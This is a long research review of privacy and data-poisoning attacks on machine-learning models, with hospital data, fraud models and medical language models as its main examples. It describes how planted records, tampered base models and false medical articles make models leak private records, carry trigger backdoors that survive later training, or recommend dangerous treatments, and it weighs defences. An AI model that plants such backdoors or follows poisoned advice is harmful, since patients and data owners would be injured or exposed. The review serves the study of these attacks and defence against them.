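In their other test, they gave each patient a random label, A or B, which no medical knowledge could predict. They added it to the end of the patient's history and trained a second model on these histories. This model favoured the right label with an AUROC of 0.549 for training patients, against 0.500 for other patients. So it had stored a little about individuals, though hardly ever enough for a confident guess. A model that the team deliberately overfitted to 1,000 patients scored 1.000, so the test can detect strong memorisation. These results make memorisation a less likely explanation of EHRMamba2's flags, but they do not rule it out because EHRMamba2 is a different model.

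### Rare patients and small groups

Unusual patients are likely to be the most exposed. Carlini and colleagues added odd or mislabelled pictures to a set of ordinary images and found that these were much easier to identify as members of the training set. Tonekaboni and colleagues' subgroup test therefore covers patients with a diagnosis or procedure that appears only once in the training data. They prompted the model with the patient's age and the rare code. Two codes, for dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, led to high probabilities of a sensitive diagnosis. Both codes practically state the sensitive condition, so an attacker who knew them would learn little more.

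The researchers also tested patients over 85, who make up about 5% of the data and are easier to identify. The model flagged none of them, and its AUROC stayed between 0.47 and 0.57. These results are reassuring about the 30% threshold, but the group has so few sensitive diagnoses that the test could easily miss a single patient whose record the model had memorised.

The size of the training group seems to matter more than the age of the patients. In *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders*, Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) attacked models trained on heart recordings and found the most leakage in small or single-institution cohorts, and much less in large, varied ones. The recordings not used in training came from other data sets, so part of what the attack detected may have been a hospital's equipment instead of a person.

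### The sceptical case

In *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, Domingo-Ferrer (2025) argues that researchers and European regulators overestimate all these risks. He discusses each family of attacks in turn but reports no experiments.

He illustrates membership inference with Alice, who wants to know whether her neighbour Neil's record was used to train a model. Even if she finds that records matching what she knows about Neil were in the training data, they may belong to other people with the same age, job and postcode, so Neil can plausibly deny that one of them is his. Alice could be certain only if the data covered the whole population, and then she would not need an attack to know that Neil was included. Even then, she would not learn Neil's income if the matching records showed different incomes.

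The argument is strong against an attacker who knows a few facts. It is weaker for hospital records, which are so distinctive that Stibbe and colleagues could single out a patient among 228,508 from the opening of the patient's history. Membership can also be secret when the data cover everyone in a group, since a clinic's data may include all its HIV patients without their neighbours knowing who they are. Domingo-Ferrer accepts that membership reveals the illness when everyone in the data shares it. An insurer would not need certainty to refuse someone, since a precision of 77% could be enough.

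He also relies on *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026), which he wrote with two colleagues. It examines whether published attacks work on models that are accurate and not overfitted, with a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member, and with a reasonable amount of computing. Of 61 combinations of attack and data set, 16 were precise enough and none met every condition. The point about overfitting is a fair criticism of the 2016 hospital experiment, whose model was 15 points more accurate on patients in its training data than on other patients.

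LiRA on the Texas data is among the 16. The review could not check that model for overfitting, because Carlini and colleagues did not publish its accuracy, and it judges that LiRA takes too much computation because it needs 32 to 256 shadow models. The objection about computation is the weakest. Carlini and colleagues trained an image model in six minutes, so 256 of them would take about a day, and a small hospital model should take no longer. Avoiding overfitting is not a complete defence, since they found two models with identical gaps between training and test accuracy, one of them 100 times more vulnerable than the other. Jebreel and colleagues make a better objection, that retraining a model can change which records an attack flags, so an attacker should not put much trust in one result.

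An attacker uses property inference to learn a general fact about the training data, such as whether most of the faces in it belong to white men. Domingo-Ferrer argues that this exposes the developer rather than any particular person, unless a participant's data describe only one or a few people, as when a phone trains on its owner's health readings. None of the hospital experiments here tests that claim, but it seems right for a large hospital.

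Reconstruction means recovering whole records. Domingo-Ferrer points out that testing every possible record for membership is infeasible once a record holds 64 or more bits of unpredictable information. Faster methods usually need the gradients, the adjustments a model makes during training, which outsiders rarely see. An attacker also has no sure way to tell a recovered record from an invented one. The MIMIC-IV results support him on this point, since someone who saw alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations could not know whether the model had memorized the diagnosis or only predicted it. But an attacker who already has most of a record can use attribute inference alone to look for the missing diagnosis.

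Domingo-Ferrer concludes that defences such as differential privacy, which can lower accuracy by more than ten points, may often be unnecessary. The evidence so far mostly supports him for models trained on hundreds of thousands of general patients, but it is much less reassuring about small groups. He cites a finding that language models leak far more about the data used for fine-tuning than about their original training data. Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on a few hundred patients from its HIV clinic, the model would be prone to this greater leakage. This is also the one case in which he accepts that knowing a patient's record was in the training data reveals a diagnosis.

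## Planted records that make a model reveal other people's data

The attackers in the hospital experiments only queried a finished model. An attacker who can also add a few false records before training can make the model leak far more about a chosen person, even someone whose record would otherwise be too ordinary to detect. Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *Truth Serum*, and later work found a similar danger in ready-made models that customers download and train further.

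### Making one record decisive

Suppose a clinic for people with HIV trains a model to predict which patients will need a hospital stay within a year. An attacker wants to know whether the training data includes his neighbour, who he knows has not been in hospital. He needs the model's prediction for her to depend on whether the clinic used her record. Planting correct copies of that record would not help, because the model would then be confident about her either way.

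With a nearest-neighbour model, which takes a majority vote among the most similar patients, he can arrange this exactly. Suppose the model uses five patients and her real record would be marked "not admitted". He plants four copies of her record, two marked "not admitted" and two marked "admitted", and a fifth, almost identical record marked "admitted". If her real record is in the data, the five closest are the four copies and hers, and the vote is three to two for "not admitted". If it is missing, the near-copy takes its place and the vote is three to two for "admitted", so he needs only one query to learn whether her record is there.

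Neural networks have no such tie-break, so Tramèr and colleagues used a rougher method. They planted several copies of the target's record, all with the same wrong label. The model learns the wrong label, and if the genuine record is also in the training data, it becomes an outlier with an unusually strong influence on the model. When the target was a picture of a ship and there was no poisoning, the model's confidence in "ship" was above 99.9% whether or not it had trained on the picture. With 16 mislabelled copies, the confidence was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the picture was in the training data and at most 2.4% if it was not, so a confidence above 2.4% showed that the model had trained on the picture.

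The table shows the gains for membership inference on small photographs and for attribute inference on US census records, where the attacker guessed a person's sex. The last row shows a version of the attack with no particular target.

| Attack | False records | Members or women found at a 0.1% false-positive rate | False-positive rate when the attack finds half of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership, one target | 8 per target (0.03% of the data) | 7% → 59% | 24% → 0.05% |
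| Sex, one target | 16 per target (under 0.1%) | 1% → 30% | 39% → 1.2% |
| Membership, everyone | half of all the data | 9% → 16% | 24% → 3% |

The first attack was larger than it appears from the percentages per target. The researchers attacked 250 pictures at once, so eight copies of each came to 2,000 false records, about 7% of the training set. With up to 4,000 false records, accuracy fell from 92% to 88%, which the model's owner might notice. However, a repeat with only 50 targets gave similar results.

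Poisoning raised the risk most for the pictures that were safest before. Among the 5% that were hardest to identify as training data, four false copies raised the share found from 0.1% to 43%. The attack already found 73% of the most exposed pictures, so their risk had less room to rise. A patient with a common medical history therefore can't rely on being inconspicuous. Poisoning also removes most of the need for shadow models. With 16 copies, applying the same confidence threshold to every picture found 43% of members, which weakens the objection of Jebreel and colleagues that good attacks take too much computation.

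The census result bears on the earlier dispute about imputation. Without poisoning, the attack on the model did worse than imputation, so the model gave the attacker no advantage. With four or more false copies, the attack beat imputation, and the extra success came from the person's own record. By McSherry's test, this is a leak of private information.

For text, Tramèr and colleagues hid random six-digit numbers in a collection of Wikipedia articles and trained small language models on it. The attacker knew the passage before the number and ranked all million possible numbers. Choosing an odd passage to precede the secret and planting that passage 64 times with a false ending cut the median number of guesses from 9,018 to 230. The planted text was about 0.3% of the total. On average, the attack reduced guesses about 16-fold when the attacker could choose the passage and about 3.5-fold when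 they could not. Someone who designs the form in which hospital staff type their notes, for example, could choose the passage.

In all the targeted attacks, the attacker must know most of the victim's record before training starts. The planted records must also escape the data owner's notice, and Tramèr and colleagues made no attempt to disguise them. A search for duplicates would find the copies, but only if someone can inspect the data.

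### Hospitals and banks that train together

When organisations train a model together, often nobody can inspect all the records. A fraud model learns more from twenty banks than from one, and a diagnosis model gets more rare cases if several hospitals contribute, but the law and commercial rivalry discourage them from handing records to each other. There are two main ways to train a model without doing so. In federated learning, which the Fairis experiments used, the participants share only model updates. In secure multiparty computation, they split their data into encrypted shares, and servers train on the shares without seeing any records. Google Cloud and SWIFT, the network that carries international payment messages, have used federated learning against fraud in cross-border payments, according to *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026).

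Neither method checks that the records are true. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey that uses four hospitals training a diagnostic model as its example, notes that federated learning does not ensure the integrity of contributed data. Secure computation promises that the parties learn nothing beyond the agreed result, but the result is a model, and a dishonest hospital can follow the protocol exactly while choosing records that make the model reveal other hospitals' data. The last row of the table describes such a case, in which one of two equal partners gives all its records the same label and everyone in the other partner's data becomes easier to identify.

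A dishonest data owner can also corrupt a model's decisions. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) trained models on data from 20 owners under secure computation. An attacker controlling one owner planted a backdoor that worked every time, and a targeted attack succeeded more than 83% of the time, without obviously changing overall accuracy.

Credit and medical tables can be as vulnerable as photographs. *TabPATE* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) tested a tabular foundation model of the kind that Alparslan poisoned. On the German credit data, an attack without poisoning found 4.7% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and adding 20 mislabelled copies of the target raised this to 99.8%. On diabetes records the figure rose from 6.6% to 98.2%. On blood donors it reached only 15%, and ten copies gave 0%, worse than no poisoning. Twenty copies make up at least about 2%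 of the German data, a far larger share than in the photograph experiment.

Developers of these systems do not always test for planted records. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Fraud Detection in Payment Transactions with NVIDIA FLARE* (2026), a study of joint fraud detection by financial institutions, assumed that every participant was honest and left poisoning to later work.

### Tampered base models

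A company that fine-tunes a model on its own premises shares its records with nobody, but it usually starts from a base model that someone else published. In *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024), the publisher is the attacker and alters some of the model's weights to act as single-use traps. When a customer's record sets off a trap during fine-tuning, the ordinary training update stores a copy of the record in the weights and disables the trap, so that later records do not overwrite the copy. Anyone who can inspect the fine-tuned weights can read the record.

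The researchers recovered dozens of training examples from an image model and from BERT, a language model, including recognisable pictures and almost perfect sentences. With query access alone, they could tell with certainty whether a chosen record had been used in training, but could rebuild whole records only from simple models. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, likewise found that tampering with a base model lets an attacker who can only send queries detect much more often whether a record was in the training data.

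The trap attack requires the customer to retrain all the weights, while many customers adjust only a small part of them. The tampered models also lost some accuracy. A trap fails if the model happens to classify the record correctly, which has a probability of about 1/C for a model with C categories. That is 1% for the 101 categories in one of the image tests, but it would be 50% for a yes-or-no credit model. In large models, failed traps can ruin the whole fine-tuning run. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how the attack would work on lending models.

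*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on language models that businesses customise. Before releasing a model, the publisher trains it to repeat queries from its training data when given a secret instruction. This behaviour survives fine-tuning and extends to the customer's data, so the publisher can extract that data just by querying the customised model. In tests on four open models, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 fine-tuning queries word for word, and up to 94.9% when the attacker knew how each one began. The models' scores on general ability tests hardly changed. For one mid-sized model, the attacker recovered 39.6% of the queries, compared with 9.1% when giving the same instruction to a model that had not been tampered with.

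The test data were public questions, some of them about finance. The attack recovers queries but not answers, which would still expose patients' notes if a hospital's queries contained them. The leak depends on whether the model is trained to predict the queries as well as the answers, as it is in some common software. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model to predict only the answers, the best of ten guesses matched 14% of a query on average, down from 64%. This defence isn't available to developers who train on plain documents, because they have no separate queries to exclude. Looking for the backdoor is unreliable, because the publisher can choose an instruction that no customer would think to try.

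### When poisoning spoils the test

Membership inference can also be used legitimately as evidence. An author may want to show that a company trained a model on her novel, or an auditor to confirm that a lender's data included a minority group. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that poisoning can make such tests give the wrong answer.

If the training data contain a close paraphrase of a sentence, it is unclear whether the sentence itself counts as a member, so recent work also counts near neighbours, such as any text that shares seven consecutive words or word fragments. An attacker can exploit the difference between that definition and what the test detects. He can plant text that falls outside the definition but affects the model much as a novel would, so that the test wrongly indicates that the company trained on the novel. He can also replace a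 genuine neighbour with one that still meets the definition but barely affects the model.

Mangaokar and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on 100,000 background texts and 500 texts of interest, then used five tests to try to tell the texts of interest from 500 others. Hiding a member took one replacement, and making a non-member look like a member took ten. Under the seven-fragment definition, the best test's AUROC on a set of texts containing personal details fell from 0.65 to 0.09, where 0.5 is chance. A method that assesses a whole data set at once also produced wrong results with high confidence, in both directions.

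They also proved that accuracy and resistance pull against each other:

advantage on clean data + advantage on poisoned data ≤ δ*

A test's advantage is the amount by which its true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate, added up over all thresholds. δ* measures how imperfectly the attacker can imitate the effect of one text with another. If the imitation is perfect, δ* is zero, and a test that beats guessing by some amount on clean data must do worse than guessing by at least that amount on poisoned data.

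A judge could use an AUROC of 0.09 by believing the opposite of what the test reported, but only if he knew which texts the attacker had targeted. The finding is therefore consistent with *Truth Serum*, since planted records make the test more accurate for the person who planted them and can mislead everyone else. The tests were weak even on clean data, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.65. The experiments covered only fine-tuning on text, so they do not show how well the tests would work for a patient's claim about a hospital's table.

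### Defences that cover both attacks

Differential privacy is the one defence that provably limits both leaks of personal data and the effects of poisoning. Its guarantee holds for any data set, including a poisoned one, so false copies cannot make a patient's record more influential than ε allows. It also limits how much false records can change decisions, but this limit weakens as their number grows. Adding p false records can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e^(pε). For eight records, that factor is about 2.2 at ε = 0.1 and nearly 3,000 at ε = 1.

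Developers often choose a large ε because they believe real leaks stay far below the theoretical limit. Feng and Tramèr found that with a tampered base model the leak came close to the limit, and they consider ε values above 8 unsafe unless the customer trusts the model's publisher.

The accuracy lost to these defences varies a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned with differential privacy, their extraction attack recovered almost nothing, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 14% to between 1% and 5%, and training took about 1.5 times as long. TabPATE divides the private records among many copies of a model, has them vote on labels for invented records, adds noise to the votes and releases only the invented records with their labels. At ε = 10, this reduced an ordinary membership attack on the German credit data to near chance. Balanced accuracy, the average of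 the accuracies on good and bad borrowers, fell from 67% to 57%, where guessing gives 50%. On the diabetes data, accuracy did not fall. Wahdany and colleagues did not test TabPATE against their poisoning attack, and the formal guarantee at ε = 10 is very weak.

Tramèr and colleagues found that capping how much any one record could affect training gave only partial protection. A moderate cap weakened the targeted attack but left ordinary membership inference almost as strong as before, and it did nothing against a partner who supplied half the data. A severe cap brought ordinary membership inference close to chance but cut accuracy from 91% to 87%.

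SafeNet protects pooled data by having each owner train a separate model on its own records. The servers discard models that do badly on a shared test set, and the rest vote on each case. Because the records never mix, one owner's false records cannot turn a rival's patient into an outlier, and they sway only one vote. If 14 of 20 banks' models vote to approve and six to refuse, an attacker would need to control four of the 14 just to force a tie. Adding noise to the votes gives differential privacy for each owner's whole data set, but each noisy answer uses up some of the privacy budget. Training was 39 times faster than under one secure-computation system, but predictions are slower because every model must run, and accuracy can suffer when owners' data differ widely. The method also doesn't help when only two hospitals pool data, since neither has a majority.

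Combining defences can reduce accuracy more than either does alone. Nayak (2024), in *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation*, simulated 20 institutions training a shared model, with five of them sending reversed updates. When the server discarded the most extreme updates before averaging, the model reached 77% accuracy, compared with 84% with no attack. When the institutions also added privacy noise, accuracy fell to 65%, because the noise made honest updates harder to tell from hostile ones. About 70% of the records belonged to one class, so always guessing that class would have been more accurate than using both defences. The data were artificial and the test was small, so the figures are a poor guide to how much accuracy a real group of banks would lose.

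## Medical language models: false articles in the training text

The false records described so far were mostly rows in a table, which a bank or hospital could in principle check one by one. A language model, a program that generates text, learns from billions of words of articles, books and web pages that nobody has read in full. Doctors and patients ask such models medical questions, so an attacker who gets false articles into the training text may be able to change the advice they receive.

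### How a false sentence becomes an answer

The training program splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point the model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the program adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. It minimises

L = −average of log P(next token | the tokens before it)

Suppose 100 passages begin "the usual treatment for appendicitis is", and 98 of them continue with "surgery" and two with "honey". The training loss L is lowest when the model gives "surgery" a probability of 98% and "honey" 2%, regardless of which answer is true. The next word is also the label, so whoever writes the text supplies the label.

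Developers call this stage pretraining. Afterwards they fine-tune the model on sample conversations, and then usually train it on pairs of answers with the better one marked, so that it follows instructions and refuses dangerous requests.

The Pile, a public collection that many developers have used for pretraining, has 22 parts. Alber, Yang and colleagues, whose experiment is the main evidence on this kind of attack, sorted the parts by whether a stranger could insert a false article if someone rebuilt the collection today. In the supplement to their paper, they classed the PubMed research archives as stable because the US National Library of Medicine regulates them. The vulnerable parts include raw web pages, comment sites and video subtitles. Most mentions of medical subjects come from PubMed, but a significant share come from raw web pages. The team classed Wikipedia as stable because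 its volunteers remove vandalism, but accepted that the snapshot trick described earlier could get past those volunteers.

### Two thousand articles about vaccines

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. These topics are mentioned more than 14 million times in the Pile, according to the news site TechSpot. The researchers had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, write false articles on half the topics and kept the rest for comparison. It produced 150,000 articles in a day, and each batch of 50,000 cost less than $100. One was a fabricated study purporting to show that surgeons can safely open a patient's skull without anaesthetic. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, an attacker could hide such articles in a web page as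 text that visitors don't see but an automated collector picks up.

The team then trained its own models on text mixed with false articles. It did not poison GPT-4 or LLaMA 2, although NYU Langone's account gives that impression. For each of six models with 1.3 billion weights, false articles on one field made up 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens. These models produced more harmful text about the attacked topics and about medical topics that the articles had not covered.

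Next the researchers looked for the smallest amount of false text about vaccines that still worked. Their larger model had 4 billion weights and learned from about 100 billion tokens. They replaced 0.001% of these, or one million tokens, with 2,000 false articles. In *Poison the AI Well*, Victor Tangermann quotes the paper's figure of $5 for the cost of writing them.

To measure harm, the researchers had each model continue openings such as "side effects of" followed by the name of a vaccine. Clinicians read hundreds of these passages, from poisoned and clean models, and judged whether each could harm a patient. Harmful content rose by 4.8% at the smallest dose, and TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the poisoned model's answers contained false information. The 4.8% must mean percentage points, because a relative rise of that size, from about 6.9% to 7.2%, would not have shown up in a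 few hundred passages. That puts the clean model at about 2.5%.

The evidence for an effect at the smallest dose, 0.001%, is weaker than the headlines suggest. Babatunde Carew, who summarised the paper for other physicians, gives P = 0.038, so a rise at least this large would occur about once in 26 tries if the articles had no effect. The team tested several doses and reported the lowest that had a significant effect, which makes a chance result more likely. The clearer effects at higher doses make a real effect at 0.001% plausible, but its size is uncertain. Carew also notes that the team used only one training collection.

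The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on five standard multiple-choice medical tests, drawn from sources such as licensing exams. This is not surprising, because two of the tests have only 272 and 265 questions, so chance can move a score by about 3 percentage points, and few of the questions would have been about vaccines. A developer who relied on these scores would have released a poisoned model.

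The researchers also tried three common ways to repair a poisoned model, and none significantly reduced the harm. They added an instruction to keep to evidence-based medicine, supplied the most relevant PubMed abstract with each prompt, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. These models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a commercial chatbot.

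Supplying a model with documents also lets an attacker produce the same wrong advice by poisoning the documents instead of the model. In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (Zhang, Zeng and Xin, 2026), misleading passages cut a model's accuracy on medical questions from 85.7% to 33.3%. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), five models gave plausible wrong answers when fewer than 1% of the entries in a database of medical images and reports were planted.

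### Checking answers against a graph of facts

Alber and colleagues proposed to check what the model writes instead of repairing it. Their check uses a knowledge graph, a database of facts in the form "concept, relation, concept", such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". The graph, compiled automatically from PubMed, has 21,706 concepts and 416,302 facts. The check works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the passage and rewrites its medical statements in the three-part form.
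2. A smaller model finds the concepts and relation in the graph that are closest in meaning to each statement, so that "lung cancer" matches "lung carcinoma".
3. The program looks for that combination in the graph. If the statement is a denial, such as "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke", the program reverses the result.
4. It marks a passage as possible misinformation if the graph does not confirm what it states.

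Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025) reports that the check was tested on 1,000 random passages. It caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. It classified 78.1% of all passages correctly.

These three figures imply a high rate of false alarms. They are consistent only if about 715 of the 1,000 passages were harmful. In that case, the check caught 657 of them and missed 58, but it also flagged 161 of the 285 harmless passages, or 56%. In use, far fewer answers would be harmful. If 70 in 1,000 were, as in the vaccine experiment, the check would catch 64 of them and wrongly flag about 525 others, so only 11% of its warnings would be right. A version of the test that the supplement marks "manual" did better, with a calculated false-alarm rate of about 22%, but even then three warnings in four would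 be wrong. Doctors who saw so many false alarms would probably start to ignore the warnings.

The errors seem to come mostly from the first step. When the researchers skipped GPT-4 and ran the check on statements already in the graph's form, it was 99.4% accurate.

Some harmful advice would pass even with perfect extraction, because the graph stores only general relations between concepts. It can be used to confirm that warfarin may treat an irregular heartbeat, but a passage recommending ten times the right dose contains the same relation. The check also does not detect omissions, such as a missing warning to go to hospital at once, and it has no information about the patient. It would accept a mistaken or outdated claim that reached the graph from a paper in PubMed, and mark a new, correct finding as false if it was not yet in the graph.

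### A fixed number or a fixed share

Alber and colleagues measured their attack as a share of the training text, which let them estimate what an attack on a much larger model would take. Meta's LLaMA 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens. They estimated that poisoning 0.001% of them would take 40,000 articles, costing less than $100 in total.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for another kind of attack the poisoned share of the training text hardly matters. This is the study of 250 tampered documents that ITPro described. The researchers trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and some of the smaller ones on half or twice as much. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places and trained every combination three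 times, making 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with a short piece of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appears. They measured perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

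The 250 documents contained about 1,680 tokens each, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.00016%

In the 600-million-weight model, trained on 12 billion tokens, the same documents made up 0.0035% of the training text. Attacks with 100 documents failed in that model, even though those documents were about 0.0014% of the text, nearly nine times the share that succeeded in the largest model.

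Two further experiments gave the same result. In one, a trigger made an existing model switch from English to German. Success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a chatbot to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed stayed about the same when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

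Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026) describes poisoned fine-tuning data that had little effect alone but created a backdoor after the researchers added similar clean examples without the trigger. According to the paper, if every example contains the trigger, the model has no reason to connect it with the bad behaviour, but clean examples supply the contrast. A developer who tested a suspicious batch by training on it alone would therefore find nothing wrong.

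### Do false treatments follow the same rule?

Together, the two results do not show that a few hundred false articles could corrupt the medical advice of any model, however large. A false claim about vaccines competes with every honest article about them, whereas clean text hardly ever contradicts a trigger.

A simple calculation shows why this could matter. If a model repeated claims as often as it had read them, the probability of a false answer would be

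p / (p + t)

where p is the number of false passages and t is the number of honest passages on the same point. For a trigger, t is zero and the probability is 100% however much other text there is. With 2,000 false passages and 200,000 honest ones, it is 1%. If the developer collects twenty times as much text, t grows to 4 million and the probability falls to 0.05%. On this account the number is what counts for a backdoor, and the share is what counts for a false fact.

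*Layer of Truth* (2025) continued training models on false statements with no trigger, such as that hockey players hit a ball, and found that the models' answers changed in sudden steps instead of gradually. The same exposure also changed answers about some facts sooner than others, so no single threshold for the number of false documents is likely to hold for all of medicine. Larger models also learn more from a few examples, which could offset some of the benefit of their extra accurate training text.

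Neither team ran the test that would settle the question, which is to keep the 2,000 vaccine articles and enlarge the model and its clean text together, as Souly and colleagues did with gibberish. The answer hardly matters for the attacker's budget, since 40,000 articles cost less than $100 to write. It matters more to a developer trying to filter the text, because 40,000 articles promoting the same falsehood are easier to spot than 2,000.

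### What later training removes

The models in the vaccine and gibberish experiments were unfinished by commercial standards. An attack on a real chatbot would also have to survive the fine-tuning and preference training that follow pretraining. Souly and colleagues found in their tests that more training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, and that their pretraining attacks did not survive later training.

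Other attacks have survived later training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of up to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then put them through both later stages. They tried four attacks at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and three had effects that persisted. One made the model produce gibberish on a trigger, another made it leak the user's prompt on a trigger, and the third made it repeat false claims with no trigger. The fourth, a backdoor for evading safety training, did not persist. The gibberish attack still worked at 0.001%, the share used in the vaccine experiment.

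Of these attacks, planting false beliefs is the closest to causing wrong medical advice. The researchers planted 50 false factual comparisons, for example that California is larger than Texas, and 50 preferences for one product over another. They counted an attack as successful when the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. Because this attack needs no trigger, it affects everyone who asks about the subject. But the poisoned text came to 100 million tokens, 100 times as much as the vaccine articles, and the researchers looked for the minimum amount of poisoned text only for the gibberish attack. It is unknown whether the effects of false medical text would survive the same training if that text made up only 0.001% of the data.

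Newer evidence favours the attacker, at least for backdoors. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor by poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining text. It survived fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data, and it worked better in larger models. Ordinary prose that stated the false rule was usually more effective than imitation conversations, and false medical articles are also ordinary prose.

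### Poisoned answers to patients' notes

An attacker can do more damage with less text at the fine-tuning stage. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the intensive-care records used in the memorisation tests. They asked three questions about each patient: whether to recommend a Covid-19 vaccine, which drug to prescribe, and which tests to order. GPT-4 wrote one honest and one harmful answer to each question. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding, and ordered a long list of scans.

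The researchers fine-tuned several models on the answers for 1,000 patients and tested them on the other 200. The table shows how often three of the models gave each recommendation after training on honest answers and after training on harmful ones.

| Recommendation | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Llama-3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 99.5% → 2.5% | 99.5% → 20.4% | 100% → 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% → 77.1% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 5.5% → 94.5% |
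| CT scan | 58.2% → 88.6% | 75.0% → 92.0% | 73.6% → 97.0% |
| MRI scan | 21.9% → 85.1% | 45.5% → 97.0% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

The models also gave reasons, so a reader without medical training might not notice anything wrong. Some of the advice was dangerous for particular patients, such as ibuprofen for people with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. The fact graph would be poorly suited to catching such errors, because they depend on the patient's condition.

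The poisoned models in the table had learned only from harmful answers, so the poisoning rate was 100%. That is realistic if the attacker fine-tunes a model himself and offers it to hospitals, as with the tampered base models described earlier, but much less so if he can only slip a few records into a hospital's own data. When the researchers mixed honest and harmful answers, the harmful recommendations became more common as the harmful share grew, and those for CT scans and X-rays levelled off only at about 75%. No trigger separated the two kinds of answer, so the honest ones directly contradicted the harmful ones. The p / (p + t) formula predicts this dependence on the harmful share. In the fine-tuning experiment of Souly and colleagues, by contrast, a trigger made the amount of clean data almost irrelevant.

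Yang, Jin and colleagues conclude that poisoning had little or no effect on scores in standard medical tests, but their figures for GPT-4o include two drops that could expose an attack. The version trained to give the dangerous drug combination scored 61.2% on PubMedQA, a test based on research abstracts, compared with 67.7% for the unpoisoned version. The anti-vaccine version scored 69.9% on a set of medical entrance-exam questions, against 73.6%. Both gaps are more than three times the standard error, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the other gaps were small, and a hospital that received only the poisoned model would have no unpoisoned version to compare it with.

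Using GPT-4 to screen out the harmful answers failed. It was less than 1% accurate at telling them from honest ones, which presumably means that it classed nearly all of them as honest. Two other defences helped somewhat. Poisoned versions of Llama-3.3 had larger weights than honest ones, and shrinking the largest weights cut the success rate for unnecessary X-rays from 100% to 72%, but had less effect on the other attacks. Rewording the questions before they reached the model reduced the success of the fine-tuning attack by an average of 43% for GPT-4o and 17% for Llama-3.3. However, that attack had used the same wording in training and testing. Training on reworded questions removed most of the defence's benefit for GPT-4o and all of it for Llama-3.3.

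## Thefts and poisonings recorded outside the laboratory

In the experiments on medical language models, the researchers planted the false articles, so they knew how many there were. Outside the laboratory, attackers seldom explain what they did, and their victims have commercial and legal reasons to say little. Thefts are still fairly well documented, because thieves advertise what they have taken and companies must by law notify the people affected. Two break-ins from 2026 are especially relevant, one at the hiring firm Mercor and one at Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models for other developers. Fewer real poisonings have been recorded, and those are more disputed.

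### How the thieves reached Mercor

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, bankers and other experts to write and mark material that AI companies use to train their models. Its software interviews applicants on video, and so helps to make a consequential decision about who gets work. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

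The break-in at Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free third-party library that connects programs to AI services. Developers download it about 97 million times a month. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions on PyPI, the main public store for Python software. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. They were designed to collect passwords and access keys, including those for databases and cloud accounts, and send them to the attackers.

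Security researchers attribute the malicious versions of LiteLLM to a group called TeamPCP. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), explains how the attackers could publish them. LiteLLM's developers routinely checked their code with a security scanner called Trivy, which the attackers had already compromised, and their system did not require a fixed, known version of it. The scanner ran in the same environment as the release tools, where the developers also kept their long-lived publishing passwords.

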